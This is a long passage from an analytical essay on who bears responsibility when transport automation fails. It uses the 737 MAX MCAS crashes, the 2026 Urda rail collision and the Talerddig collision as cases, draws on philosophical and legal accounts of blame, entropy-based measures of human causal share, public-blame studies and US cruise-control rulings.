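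MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the air met the aircraft. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same surface as MCAS. But if the sensor still read high, MCAS began again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing had limited each push to 2.5 degrees, but the limit reset each time, so the pushes could add up.

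Pilots of earlier 737s could stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column, the natural response when the nose drops. MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing made it bypass this cut-out. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

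A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and reached their destination. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could therefore have avoided the accident, although that crew had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. The crew's written report of the fault was incomplete, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

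On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew used the cut-out switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the air loads on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

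An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped crews understand the fault. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have one, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, after it began delivering the aircraft, and planned to correct it in a later software update. Most of the fleet, including the Lion Air aircraft, flew without a working alert.

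Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to recognise the unwanted movement and counter it promptly if MCAS went wrong. Congressional investigators later reported that Boeing had assumed they would respond in about four seconds, and that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. At MCAS's normal rate, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten.

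In September 2019 the NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested this assumption. Boeing had simulated the unwanted tail movement, but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the real flights, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and height readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first, and the assumed time made no allowance for this. The NTSB asked the US aviation regulator to make manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts.

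The NTSB also faulted the pilots. Commenting on Ethiopia's final report, it agreed that MCAS had helped cause the second accident, but argued that the crew could have recovered if they had followed existing procedures. They had left the engines near take-off power, and the resulting speed made the hand wheel so hard to turn. This is a fair criticism of how they flew but a less convincing defence of the design, because Boeing had relied on average crews to react quickly amid several alarms, even though one of its own test pilots had been too slow at the same task.

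The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing could have built in these limits from the start. Holding the pilots responsible assumed that they had final authority, and the limits would have left them with it.

### Restarting the trains at Urda

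At 08:31 on 28 October 2026, LZB, a protection system that continuously monitors trains and can brake them automatically, failed on the high-speed line from Madrid to Seville. The failure was announced, because it stopped six trains along about 63 kilometres of line. The trains were safe while they stood still, and the drivers at Urda, in central Spain, did not have to override an automatic system to take control.

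Twenty-two minutes later, a Renfe high-speed train, AVE 2080, ran into the back of a stationary train belonging to another company, Iryo. The collision killed 69 people and injured more than 200. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarises the first note from AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigation authority. After the failure, trains had to run under the lineside signals alone. Controllers at Atocha station in Madrid sent the drivers formal messages telling them how to proceed.

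According to La Voz de Galicia's *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026), the correct standard message for AVE 2080 was an order to continue "on sight" to the next station signal. On-sight running means driving slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track, and never faster than 40 km/h. The controller instead dictated a standard message for a train whose equipment needs resetting, telling the driver to switch LZB off and on again and resume "normal running", which allowed up to 200 km/h.

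The times below come from AITAT's note, recordings that the Spanish radio network SER broadcast, and the reconstruction in Sáiz-Pardo (2026), *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails |
| 08:36 | The controller authorises AVE 2080 to resume normal running |
| 08:41 | The Iryo driver reports that she is stopped at the entrance to Urda |
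| 08:43 | First clear sign that AVE 2080 is moving |
| 08:48 | The Iryo driver reports that she still cannot restart LZB |
| 08:51 | AVE 2080 reaches about 236 km/h, nearly 8 km from the Iryo train |
| 08:53 | The trains collide at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

At 40 km/h, AVE 2080 would have covered less than 7 kilometres between 08:43 and 08:53. The Iryo train was about 25 kilometres ahead when the controller gave the order, so on-sight running would have prevented the collision at that time and given the driver a good chance of stopping later.

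The control room also had time to correct the mistake. *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off* (Igea, 2026) gives a stopping distance of about three kilometres from 250 km/h. A warning to AVE 2080 when the Iryo driver called at 08:48 would have left ample room to stop, and one at 08:51 would probably still have been enough. Instead, according to Subrayado's *¿Con marcha normal?*, the controller told the Iryo driver to carry on when she could and to call if she had a problem. The recordings contain no warning to AVE 2080.

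### Two drivers who questioned the order

The driver of another train received the same instruction to resume normal running and refused it. He told the control room that he had to run on sight, and the controller agreed and corrected the message. Sáiz-Pardo reports that AITAT and the Guardia Civil, the police force investigating the crash, have confirmed the refusal.

Antonio Acedo, the driver of AVE 2080, who died in the collision, also questioned his order. El País' *Difunden audios claves del momento previo al mortal choque de trenes* (2026) gives the exchange from the recordings. The controller dictated the message in stages so that both men had the same wording. When the controller reached "normal running", Acedo asked whether he meant normal running, and the controller said yes.

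One can argue that Acedo was at fault. His cab display had shown a target speed of zero before LZB stopped working. Under the drivers' rule book, this means that a train is occupying the track ahead, up to the next station's entry signal. He therefore had evidence that the order was wrong, and another driver showed that a firm objection could work.

But Acedo had reported the zero reading to the control room, and he questioned the order before obeying it. The controller could see where the trains were, while Acedo could not see a train 25 kilometres ahead. At more than 200 km/h, he needed at least two kilometres to stop, so keeping a good lookout was unlikely to save him. Spain's railway gave drivers enough information to object, but relied on them to keep objecting after a controller had told them they were wrong.

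It is also unclear which signals Acedo saw. The transport minister, Óscar Puente, spoke of a red light, but the headline of a DiarioSabemos article about his reconstruction, *Un aviso sin respuesta, una señal en verde y un AVE* (2026), refers to a green one. These may have been different signals, but a driver who passed a red light would bear much more of the blame than one who passed a green.

### The minister, the unions and the investigators

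Puente blamed the control room's order, which he called "inexplicable". He stressed that the controller was experienced and had support, and that there had been time to correct the mistake. Diario de Navarra's *Óscar Puente señala a los controladores* (2026) reports his claims that the control room's screens were working and that the order broke basic rules. He also said that LZB had at first worked correctly by stopping the trains.

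Igea reports that Puente said the decision could not be attributed to a single person. Puente admitted that LZB's replacement was a year late, and denied using a worker as a "shield" against calls for his resignation.

Daily Sabah reports that Raquel Ayllón, a spokesperson for the controllers' union SCF, told the Associated Press that the minister was blaming "a mere worker" in worsening conditions. She said she could understand human error but not the regular failure of the safety system. The drivers' union, SEMAF, said that the three-decade-old LZB had failed repeatedly before and that the railway should have replaced it.

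*Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) adds details that support the unions' complaint about workload. SCF had described a controller who had to send 104 formal messages in one shift while watching the screens. In January, staff representatives had written to the president of Adif, which runs the track and control rooms, about "constant pressure" on controllers. These details don't prove that the controller on duty on 28 October was overloaded, but six trains had just stopped at once and their drivers needed instructions.

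The minister and the unions disagree less about the facts than they seem to. The order was wrong, and staff had to give it by hand because a system that everyone knew was old had failed. The order is the better explanation for this collision, but the state of LZB and the control rooms better explains why such orders were likely to go wrong eventually.

AITAT has not yet taken a side. Its first note described a chain of failures, instructions and actions that led to the collision without the necessary safeguards taking effect. El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reported on 2 December that 69 people had died, the line was still closed and all hypotheses about the causes remained open. AITAT had filled only nine of the 15 posts in its railway branch and had borrowed an air investigator and a marine investigator to examine the site.

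### Making the restart safer

Puente resigned on 3 November, and Adif's president resigned the next day. Before leaving, Puente presented a plan to require two people in the control room to approve decisions whenever the automatic protection is not working, according to Infobae's *Accidente de Urda y elecciones generales 29-N, en directo* (2026).

A second approval would help if the second person checked the trains' positions independently. Someone who only confirmed the wording of the message could easily repeat the first person's mistake. Igea reports that at least five people in the control room should already have been monitoring the two trains, so a shortage of people was probably not the main weakness.

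AITAT proposed a simpler safeguard on 7 November. laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar la marcha a la vista* reports that AITAT recommended that, for now, trains on high-speed lines restart on sight whenever a fault forces them to rely on lineside signals. AITAT also wants control rooms to check where every train is before normal traffic resumes. It said the recommendation did not prejudge the causes of the accident.

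Under this rule, a controller would no longer have to choose between normal and on-sight running under pressure, and a driver would not have to argue with him. The train would also run slowly enough for the driver's watching the track to be a useful safeguard. There is some evidence that this works from Mataró, near Barcelona, where a controller dealing with storm damage in April 2019 sent a train along a route that he had not set correctly. The driver was running on sight, noticed that the points were in the wrong position and stopped in time, according to Sáiz-Pardo's account of the official investigation.

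The drawback is delay, because a train at 40 km/h takes more than an hour and a half to cover the 63 kilometres that the LZB failure affected, compared with about 19 minutes at 200 km/h. Each failure would therefore put controllers under pressure to return to normal running quickly, and the unions were already complaining of such pressure before the crash.

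## What makes an operator responsible

Disputes like the one over Urda are hard to settle partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his ship, meaning that it was his job to keep it safe. He got drunk every night and was responsible for losing the ship, meaning that he caused the loss. He said the storms were responsible. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths of his passengers.

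### Duty, cause, blame and liability

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate the same four senses for people who work with automation. They often go together, but each can occur without the others:

| Sense | What it means | How it can come apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | It was the person's job to keep the vehicle safe | A captain is asleep in his cabin, as he is entitled to be, when the officer of the watch runs the ship aground |
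| Cause | What the person did or failed to do made a difference | A careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van |
| Blame | The person deserves criticism | An officer sleeps through his watch and, by luck, nothing happens |
| Liability | The law can punish the person or make him pay | An employer pays for damage that its driver caused |

A rule such as the Washington Metro's Rule 3.1, which gave operators final responsibility for their passengers, determines who has the duty, but having that duty does not by itself mean that an operator caused a collision or deserves blame for one.

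Douer and Meyer give three reasons why an operator may have the duty but little influence on the outcome. His employer may not have given him the authority to act. He may have the authority but be unable to use it because he cannot follow what the machine is doing. Or he may be free to override every decision but seldom change the outcome, because of how the machine and its surroundings behave. The operator of train T-111 was not authorized to drive by hand. The Lion Air pilots had the authority to fly the aircraft but did not work out in time what was pushing its nose down.

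Even so, people find it hard to separate cause from blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel worse than any bystander, and that we would think less of him if he didn't. Such a driver may say that he was responsible, but it would be a mistake to treat this as an admission of fault.

### The argument for excusing the operator

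Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, and most later accounts of blame keep some version of both excuses. Applied to required automation, they give this argument:

1. An operator deserves blame for a crash only if he knew about the danger, had control over what happened and had a fair chance to act.
2. A silent failure leaves him without the knowledge.
3. A requirement to use the automation leaves him without much of the control.
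4. An operator who must use a system that fails silently therefore does not deserve blame for the crash.

This conclusion is only about blame. An operator who is not to blame still had the duty to keep the vehicle safe, and a court might still hold them liable.

The argument works well for the Cambrian signallers in 2017, who had nothing to check their screen against, although they were not operators. Most operators have more evidence than the signallers had and more freedom to act on it.

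### What the operator could have known

We sometimes blame people for dangers they did not know about, because blame would otherwise be too easy to escape. A driver who never checks his mirrors does not know about the cyclist beside him, but we blame him because he should have known.

Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is an excuse. Gideon Rosen has argued that it excuses unless it results from an earlier wrong that the person committed knowingly. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), argued that we can blame people for failing to notice what someone with their abilities should have noticed, even if they never chose to be careless. Rosen's view would excuse most operators whose attention faded. Sher's is closer to the ordinary idea of negligence, but applying it requires a realistic estimate of what an operator can notice. The monitoring experiments suggest that operators can notice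 less than many employers assume.

An operator can sometimes see the danger even when the automation fails silently. The drivers on the Swedish test track did not know that the car would fail to brake, but most of them could see the obstacle. An operator can stop the vehicle without diagnosing the fault. Not knowing about the fault excuses him only if nothing else revealed the danger in time for him to act.

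### Earlier choices

An operator who is reading his phone when the system fails may know nothing about the danger, but he caused his own ignorance. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), called an earlier choice like picking up the phone a "benighting act". We can trace the blame for the crash back to that choice, so his ignorance does not excuse him.

Tracing works only if the blame can be traced to an earlier choice. Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), argued that people often could not have foreseen where such a choice would lead. Declining attention raises a further difficulty because it usually involves no choice. A driver whose mind wanders after 40 uneventful minutes has not decided to stop monitoring. He may deserve blame if he knew he was tired and passed several places to stop, but otherwise it is hard to say what he should have done differently.

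An operator can also deserve blame for inattention without deserving blame for the crash. Suppose a car swerves into oncoming traffic half a second before impact, too late for anyone to react. If its driver was reading his phone, he deserves blame for that, but so does a driver who did the same and got home safely. Reading the phone did not cause the crash, because watching the road would not have prevented it.

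### Control under a requirement

Rules that require automation differ in how much control they take away. The European rule on speed assistance leaves the driver in full control. The Metro's notice of November 1995 left the operator of T-111 able to stop the train, but not to choose a lower speed. Being able to stop is valuable, and a pilot does not have that option. An operator who can stop safely and sees a clear danger therefore has little excuse for carrying on.

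Employers can deter operators from using such control. The controller at Shady Grove believed that he could lose his job for overruling the automatic system. An operator under this kind of pressure still has control, but he deserves less blame, and his employer deserves a share of it.

Requiring operators to use automation can also weaken their control, because they lose practice at working manually, as Bainbridge described. An employer who has caused that loss cannot fairly cite an operator's freedom to take over as proof that the operator was in control.

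### Accepting the job

Those who hold the operator responsible can also reply that he accepted the job and its pay knowing that the work was largely monitoring. His passengers relied on him to do it. If he found he could not stay alert, he could have told his employer.

This is a good reply to an operator who knew the job's demands and ignored them. But someone who promises to do the impossible is at fault for making the promise, not for failing to keep it, and only if he should have known he couldn't keep it. An employer with access to three decades of experiments can judge better than a new recruit how well people monitor machines.

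Operators also accept the job only as it is when they take it. The operator of T-111 started work when operators still drove by hand every week, but his managers ended that practice less than three weeks later. He accepted the change only by not resigning.

### One crash in four versions

In a hypothetical case, a driver is on a motorway at night in a coach that steers itself and controls its own speed. She has been driving for two hours and has not touched her phone, but her attention has faded, as most people's would. An unlit lorry has broken down in her lane, and the coach fails to detect it. The lorry becomes visible three seconds before the last moment when braking would prevent a collision, and she brakes just after that moment.

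This case can vary in two ways. She either chose to switch the system on or did so because her employer required it. Also, either an alarm sounded ten seconds before the last moment for braking, signalling her to take over, or she got no warning. She brakes at the same moment in all four versions.

| | Failure announced | Failure silent |
|---|---|---|
| Use optional | Most blame, because she knew that she had to act and had time | Some blame, if she should have known that the system was unsuitable for this road at night |
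| Use required | Almost as much blame, because the alarm gave her the same knowledge and time | Least blame, because she did not choose the arrangement and had no warning |

When an alarm sounds, an employer's requirement to use the automation makes little difference to the operator's responsibility. The operator knows that she must take over, so the requirement does not excuse her for being slow to do so, unless she was slow because she lacked practice.

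The requirement matters more when there is no alarm. Three seconds was a short time for a driver in her state to notice an unlit lorry and realise that the coach would not brake. If she deserves blame, it is mainly for switching the system on in those conditions. If her employer made that decision, that blame moves to her employer.

The quality of the other evidence, and the time the driver had to use it, matter more than whether the system failed silently or its use was required. If the lorry has its hazard lights on and is visible for 20 seconds, she deserves blame even if she was required to use the system and it failed without warning. She deserves none for the collision if the lorry is just round a bend and visible for half a second, even if she chose to use the system. The excusing argument therefore holds for some crashes, but for fewer than it is meant to cover.

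She is responsible in all four versions in the sense that she had a duty to keep the passengers safe, but that duty does not determine how much blame she deserves.

### Talerddig, 2024

On the evening of 21 October 2024, a westbound train slid through a passing loop near Talerddig, on the same Cambrian lines as the 2017 failure, and hit an eastbound train on the single track beyond. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what the driver knew and could have done. RAIB warns readers not to use its reports to assign blame or liability, but its findings can still test the excusing argument.

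The westbound train had two systems for dropping sand on slippery rails to help the wheels grip. The automatic sander should have worked whenever the wheels slid under moderate or heavier braking. The driver could use the emergency sander once, by striking a plunger in the cab while the emergency brake was on.

The automatic sander delivered no sand, probably because of a fault in its electrical control circuit. Nothing in the cab showed whether it was working. It had passed a test the day before, but the test button powered the sand valve through a route that bypassed the two parts RAIB later found to be faulty. The train company, Transport for Wales, did not know that only a fuller depot examination could reveal such a fault, which might therefore go unnoticed for up to a fortnight.

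But the driver did not need to know about the sander to realise that the train was not stopping. Before it reached its stopping point, the driver radioed the signaller to say that it was sliding and would probably overrun. The company's instructions required drivers to use the emergency sander in this situation. RAIB simulated what would have happened if the driver had done so at different times:

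| When the driver strikes the plunger | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| When the emergency brake comes on, about 500 m before the stopping point | Stops just past the stopping point, still in the loop |
| At the stopping point | Stops just past the end of the loop |
| On leaving the loop, about 18 seconds later | Stops just past the place where the signaller had told the other train to stop |
| 75 seconds after the stopping point | Probably still collides, but at about 14 km/h instead of 39 km/h |

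The driver had roughly two minutes to use the plunger, which worked when investigators tested it. The driver was operating by hand, so no requirement to use automatic control prevented action. The driver seems to have known of the danger and had both control and enough time to act, so on these facts alone the argument for excusing the driver fails.

It is less clear whether the driver had a fair chance to think of the plunger. The driver told investigators that they had not thought of using it, recalled no training on it and had never used it. Transport for Wales said that the driver would have had the training, and its assessments included questions about when and how to use the device. The driver also knew of emergency sanders from an earlier job as a maintenance technician. But RAIB surveyed the company's other drivers and found that they too were unclear about when to use the device,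 so the problem was probably not limited to this driver. Drivers no longer had a cab simulator to practise in, and each use of the real device put a train out of service until staff recharged it.

The driver expected the rails to become less slippery, as they had on earlier occasions, and reported concentrating on the call to the signaller after deciding to make it. In the loop, the train was slowing at less than half the normal rate. At that rate it would still have stopped shortly after reaching the single track. The call ended as the train left the loop. The line then turned downhill, the rails became even more slippery, and the train stopped slowing.

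The train had also approached the loop too fast. The driver released the brakes and coasted for about five and a half seconds. RAIB calculated that if the driver had kept braking lightly instead, the train would have stopped about 30 metres past its stopping point without sand. The cab display may have contributed to this mistake. It probably left out the early warnings for the loop's 50 km/h limit because it was still showing warnings for the previous limit. The rail regulator had raised this problem when the railway was first testing the signalling. But the driver knew that the train was taking the slower side of the loop and could not explain the excess speed.

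The driver's blame for not using the plunger therefore depends largely on the disputed training. If the company trained the driver properly, the driver deserves some blame, though stress and lack of practice reduce it. If it did not, most of the blame moves to the company, because it gave the driver a duty and a device without making sure that the driver would think to use the device to carry out the duty.

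The silent failure of the automatic sander does little to excuse the driver in either case, because the driver knew that the train was sliding. The failure matters more to the question of cause. In RAIB's simulations, a train with an automatic sander working at the normal rate stopped at or very close to the right place, so nobody would have had to remember the plunger.

### Moral crumple zones

RAIB attributed the overrun to slippery rails, the lack of sand from either system and the train's approach speed. Lancefield's Press Association report on the findings, *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system*, focused its headline on the driver but also described the faults in the automatic sander. A headline about the test that could not find the fault would have been equally accurate.

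Madeleine Clare Elish named this tendency in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

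The idea describes where blame tends to fall, but it cannot show that the blame belongs elsewhere. Hart's drunken captain was also the nearest human, and he deserved his blame. To tell a scapegoat from a culprit, we still need to know what the operator could have noticed and done. Investigators also don't always blame the operator. The NTSB attributed the Shady Grove collision to the Metro's managers and board, and congressional investigators criticised Boeing over the 737 MAX. Elish's idea is best used as a reason to re-examine a finding that blames only the operator.

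### The responsibility gap

Elish was concerned that the wrong person gets blamed, but Andreas Matthias thought that there might be nobody who deserves the blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he considered machines that keep learning while in use. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own behaviour, neither can fully predict or control it, and it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

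One objection is that people who cannot predict what a machine will do may still know that it is unpredictable. If they put it on a public road anyway, they can be held responsible for that decision, just as the owner of a dangerous animal can be for letting it loose. The objection is convincing when the risk was obvious, but weaker when years of good performance had given everyone reason to trust the machine.

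Matthias's argument also does not fit most of the failures in rail, air and sea transport described so far. The relay at Talerddig and MCAS on the 737 MAX did not learn anything, and careful testing could have revealed their faults. Responsibility was hard to assign because knowledge and decisions were spread among many people, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. At Talerddig, the designers of the signalling safety case assumed that trains would brake predictably, while the company that ran the trains relied on sanders to ensure that they did. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised how much depended on the sanders. Each may deserve a small share of the blame, and the difficulty of calculating those shares does not justify giving all of it to the driver.

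### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed preventing such gaps by keeping automated systems under meaningful human control. George and colleagues summarise the two conditions for this control. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to follow the reasons of the relevant people, and the tracing condition requires that we can trace responsibility for its behaviour to at least one person. In the original account, that person must understand what the system can do and accept that they are responsible for it.

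MCAS failed the tracking condition because it pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to keep it up, and everyone concerned wanted the aircraft to stay in the air. T-111 failed the tracing condition because neither the operator, who was responsible under the Metro's rules, nor the managers who wrote those rules understood how far a train could slide.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should count when people disagree. George and colleagues note that a system may respond to the immediate reasons of its driver or to the more distant ones of designers and regulators. The Metro's automatic system followed the managers' policy and could not respond to an operator who wanted to enter a station slowly. Whether it was under meaningful human control therefore depends on whose reasons count.

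The tracing condition has a different weakness. A company could train a driver thoroughly, have him sign a statement that he understands the system, and then give him a car that fails too fast for anyone to correct. The company would then have a well-informed person to blame, closing the responsibility gap by creating a moral crumple zone. Defenders can fairly answer that the system must satisfy both conditions, and that a car steering into a motorcyclist does not track anybody's reasons, but somebody still has to find out in advance whether a real system satisfies both. According to George and colleagues, methods for doing so remain underdeveloped, and earlier evaluations relied on analysing crashes or interviewing users.

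### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer tried to measure cause directly by asking how much of what a person and a machine do together comes from the person. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible results have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. Let *Z* be the action that finally takes place, and let *Y* be everything that the machine detects, works out and selects. The human share is then

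*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action before we know anything. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's part. Under the model's assumptions, only the person can be the source of this remaining uncertainty. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

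Suppose that a system advises a train operator to brake on half of all approaches and to continue on the other half. The operator follows the advice 90 per cent of the time, whichever it is. Overall, braking and continuing are equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The operator's share is therefore about 47 per cent. It falls quickly as he follows the advice more often:

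| How often the operator follows the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system and found that the human share is often low even when a person has major functions. They concluded that a policy of simply keeping a human in the loop is misleading. They then ran two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), in which people classified items with the help of systems of different ability. They concluded from these that a person working with a far more capable system will have only a small causal share, even in a formally major role.

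A low share does not settle whether the operator is to blame, partly because the measure is an average over many occasions. An operator who departs from the advice once in 1,000 approaches has a share of about 1 per cent, but on that one approach his decision may save the train. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the model to past events. It states that the average cannot be used to analyse a single event and adds separate measures for that purpose, including one for the person's share in forming the information behind the decision.

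The measure also does not distinguish between reasons for a low share. Two operators might never intervene, one because a rule forbids it and the other because he is asleep, and both would have a share of zero. The rule helps to excuse the first, but we blame the second for his low share. A high share does not show good work either, since an operator who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent.

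Douer and Meyer describe, but do not adopt, another measure designed for single events. It gives a person's causal responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference to the outcome. At Talerddig, striking the plunger in time would have prevented the collision with everything else as it was, so *N* is 0 and the driver scores 1. If we apply the measure to equipment, the automatic sander also scores 1. Both scores are right, because either the driver or the sander could have prevented the accident, but we cannot use them to divide the blame.

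### Whom the public blames

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could correct the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. A silent failure that the driver misses fits this last case, because the car fails to detect the danger and the driver fails to correct the car.

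Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take the driver's ability into account. They recruited 250 licensed drivers for an online study and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a crash. In every version, the car had driven itself successfully for a long time before it met a situation it could not handle and asked its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so.

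Robyn was paying full attention in one version. In the others, Robyn was looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer from 0 to 100. They also rated Robyn's awareness and ability to take control.

In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and therefore less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the driver, and they did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer. They also did not blame drivers significantly more for choosing a distraction than for letting their minds wander.

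Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch because they think a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability. That standard is too generous to a driver who was reading the news, since the driver caused the loss of ability by choosing to read. Participants may have blamed the driver for that choice. But this does not explain why they blamed the daydreaming driver about as much, or why they assigned far more responsibility to the attentive driver than to the manufacturer.

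In their written explanations, many said that the driver should have supervised the car, had chosen to buy or drive it, or should have known what the manual required. This is the argument from accepting the job. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and these few held the driver less responsible.

The study provides less evidence about required automation and silent failures than its title suggests. In every version, the car signalled that it needed help, so no failure was silent, and the published descriptions mention no employer who required Robyn to use the system. Participants who based their answers on the driver's free choice might have answered differently if an employer had required the system's use. Participants also had little experience with partly automated cars, which 137 never drove and another 64 rarely drove. The comparison between kinds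 of distraction may also be weaker than it looks, because the "long" daydream lasted only a few seconds according to the published description.

Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on monitoring, and they leave open whether telling them would change their minds. The answer could matter in court. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries judge as their participants did, they may react too weakly to faults in automated cars. Lawsuits may then put too little pressure on manufacturers to correct those faults.

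## Court cases after automation failed

Courts have rarely had to decide who is responsible when required automation fails without warning. The closest rulings concern American motorists who were caught speeding and blamed their cruise control. Cruise control automatically holds a speed the driver has set, and drivers can choose not to use it.

### Speeding on cruise control

Milton Packin had his cruise control repaired one morning and then set it at 50 mph, the speed limit. He testified that he did not look at the speedometer again until the car "took off", and that he was already stopping when a New Jersey state trooper flagged him down. A court convicted him of driving at 69 mph. On appeal he argued that the device had been driving the car, and that he had meant to keep to the limit.

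In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected both arguments. It held that a motorist who hands a car over to an automatic device is still driving it and is "no less responsible for its operation" if the device fails. The court reasoned that, for public safety, drivers should not escape their legal duties by delegating them to a machine. Packin also "had but to touch the brake" to switch the device off and slow down. His good intentions were no defense, because the prosecution did not have to prove that he meant to speed.

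Packin had relied on *State v. Kremer* (1962), in which a driver went through a flashing red light in Minneapolis because his brakes had failed. The trial court accepted that the driver had had no earlier trouble with the brakes and did not know of the defect, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court of Minnesota reversed the conviction. It explained that lawmakers may punish some acts without proof of intent because people can usually prevent such acts by taking reasonable care, but that this reasoning does not apply to a driver who was not negligent and did not mean to drive on. The New Jersey judges thought the case irrelevant to Packin because he had had a chance to correct the fault.

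Kansas police caught Keith Baker driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He offered to prove that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that he had pressed its "off" and "coast" buttons and tapped the brakes without immediate success. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, convicted him and fined him $10.

In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld the conviction. It agreed that a driver would have a defence if something unforeseen, which he did not cause and could not prevent, had made him speed. But it distinguished brakes and throttles, which every car needs, from a device to which the driver "has voluntarily delegated partial control". It also noted that Baker had managed to stop when the police told him to. This is weak evidence that he could have slowed down sooner, because the device may have released by then, and no court heard evidence about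 how long it took to release.

Packin therefore lost mainly because he could have overridden the device, and Baker mainly because he had chosen to use it.

### If the driver had no choice

None of these three courts considered a device that the driver was required to use, so applying their rulings to required automation is an inference.

The reasoning in Baker's case seems to fail if the operator is required to use the automation. A train operator whose employer forbids manual driving has not voluntarily delegated control. If he cannot switch the automatic control off, it is about as essential to his train as a throttle is to a car. Under the Kansas court's distinction, he should be treated more like the driver whose brakes failed.

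Packin's case would be more difficult for a European driver who blamed his compulsory speed assistance. The public needs protection from a speeding vehicle whether or not its driver chose the automation, and a driver who can still brake has the same remedy that Packin had. Because the European driver can override the system, he would probably gain little by pointing out that the law required it.

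The two approaches would lead to different conclusions about the operator of T-111, the train that ran through Shady Grove station in 1996. He had not chosen automatic mode, but he could have stopped the train. A court that followed Packin's case closely would then have to ask whether he could have known in time that he needed to stop, which is an ordinary condition for blame.

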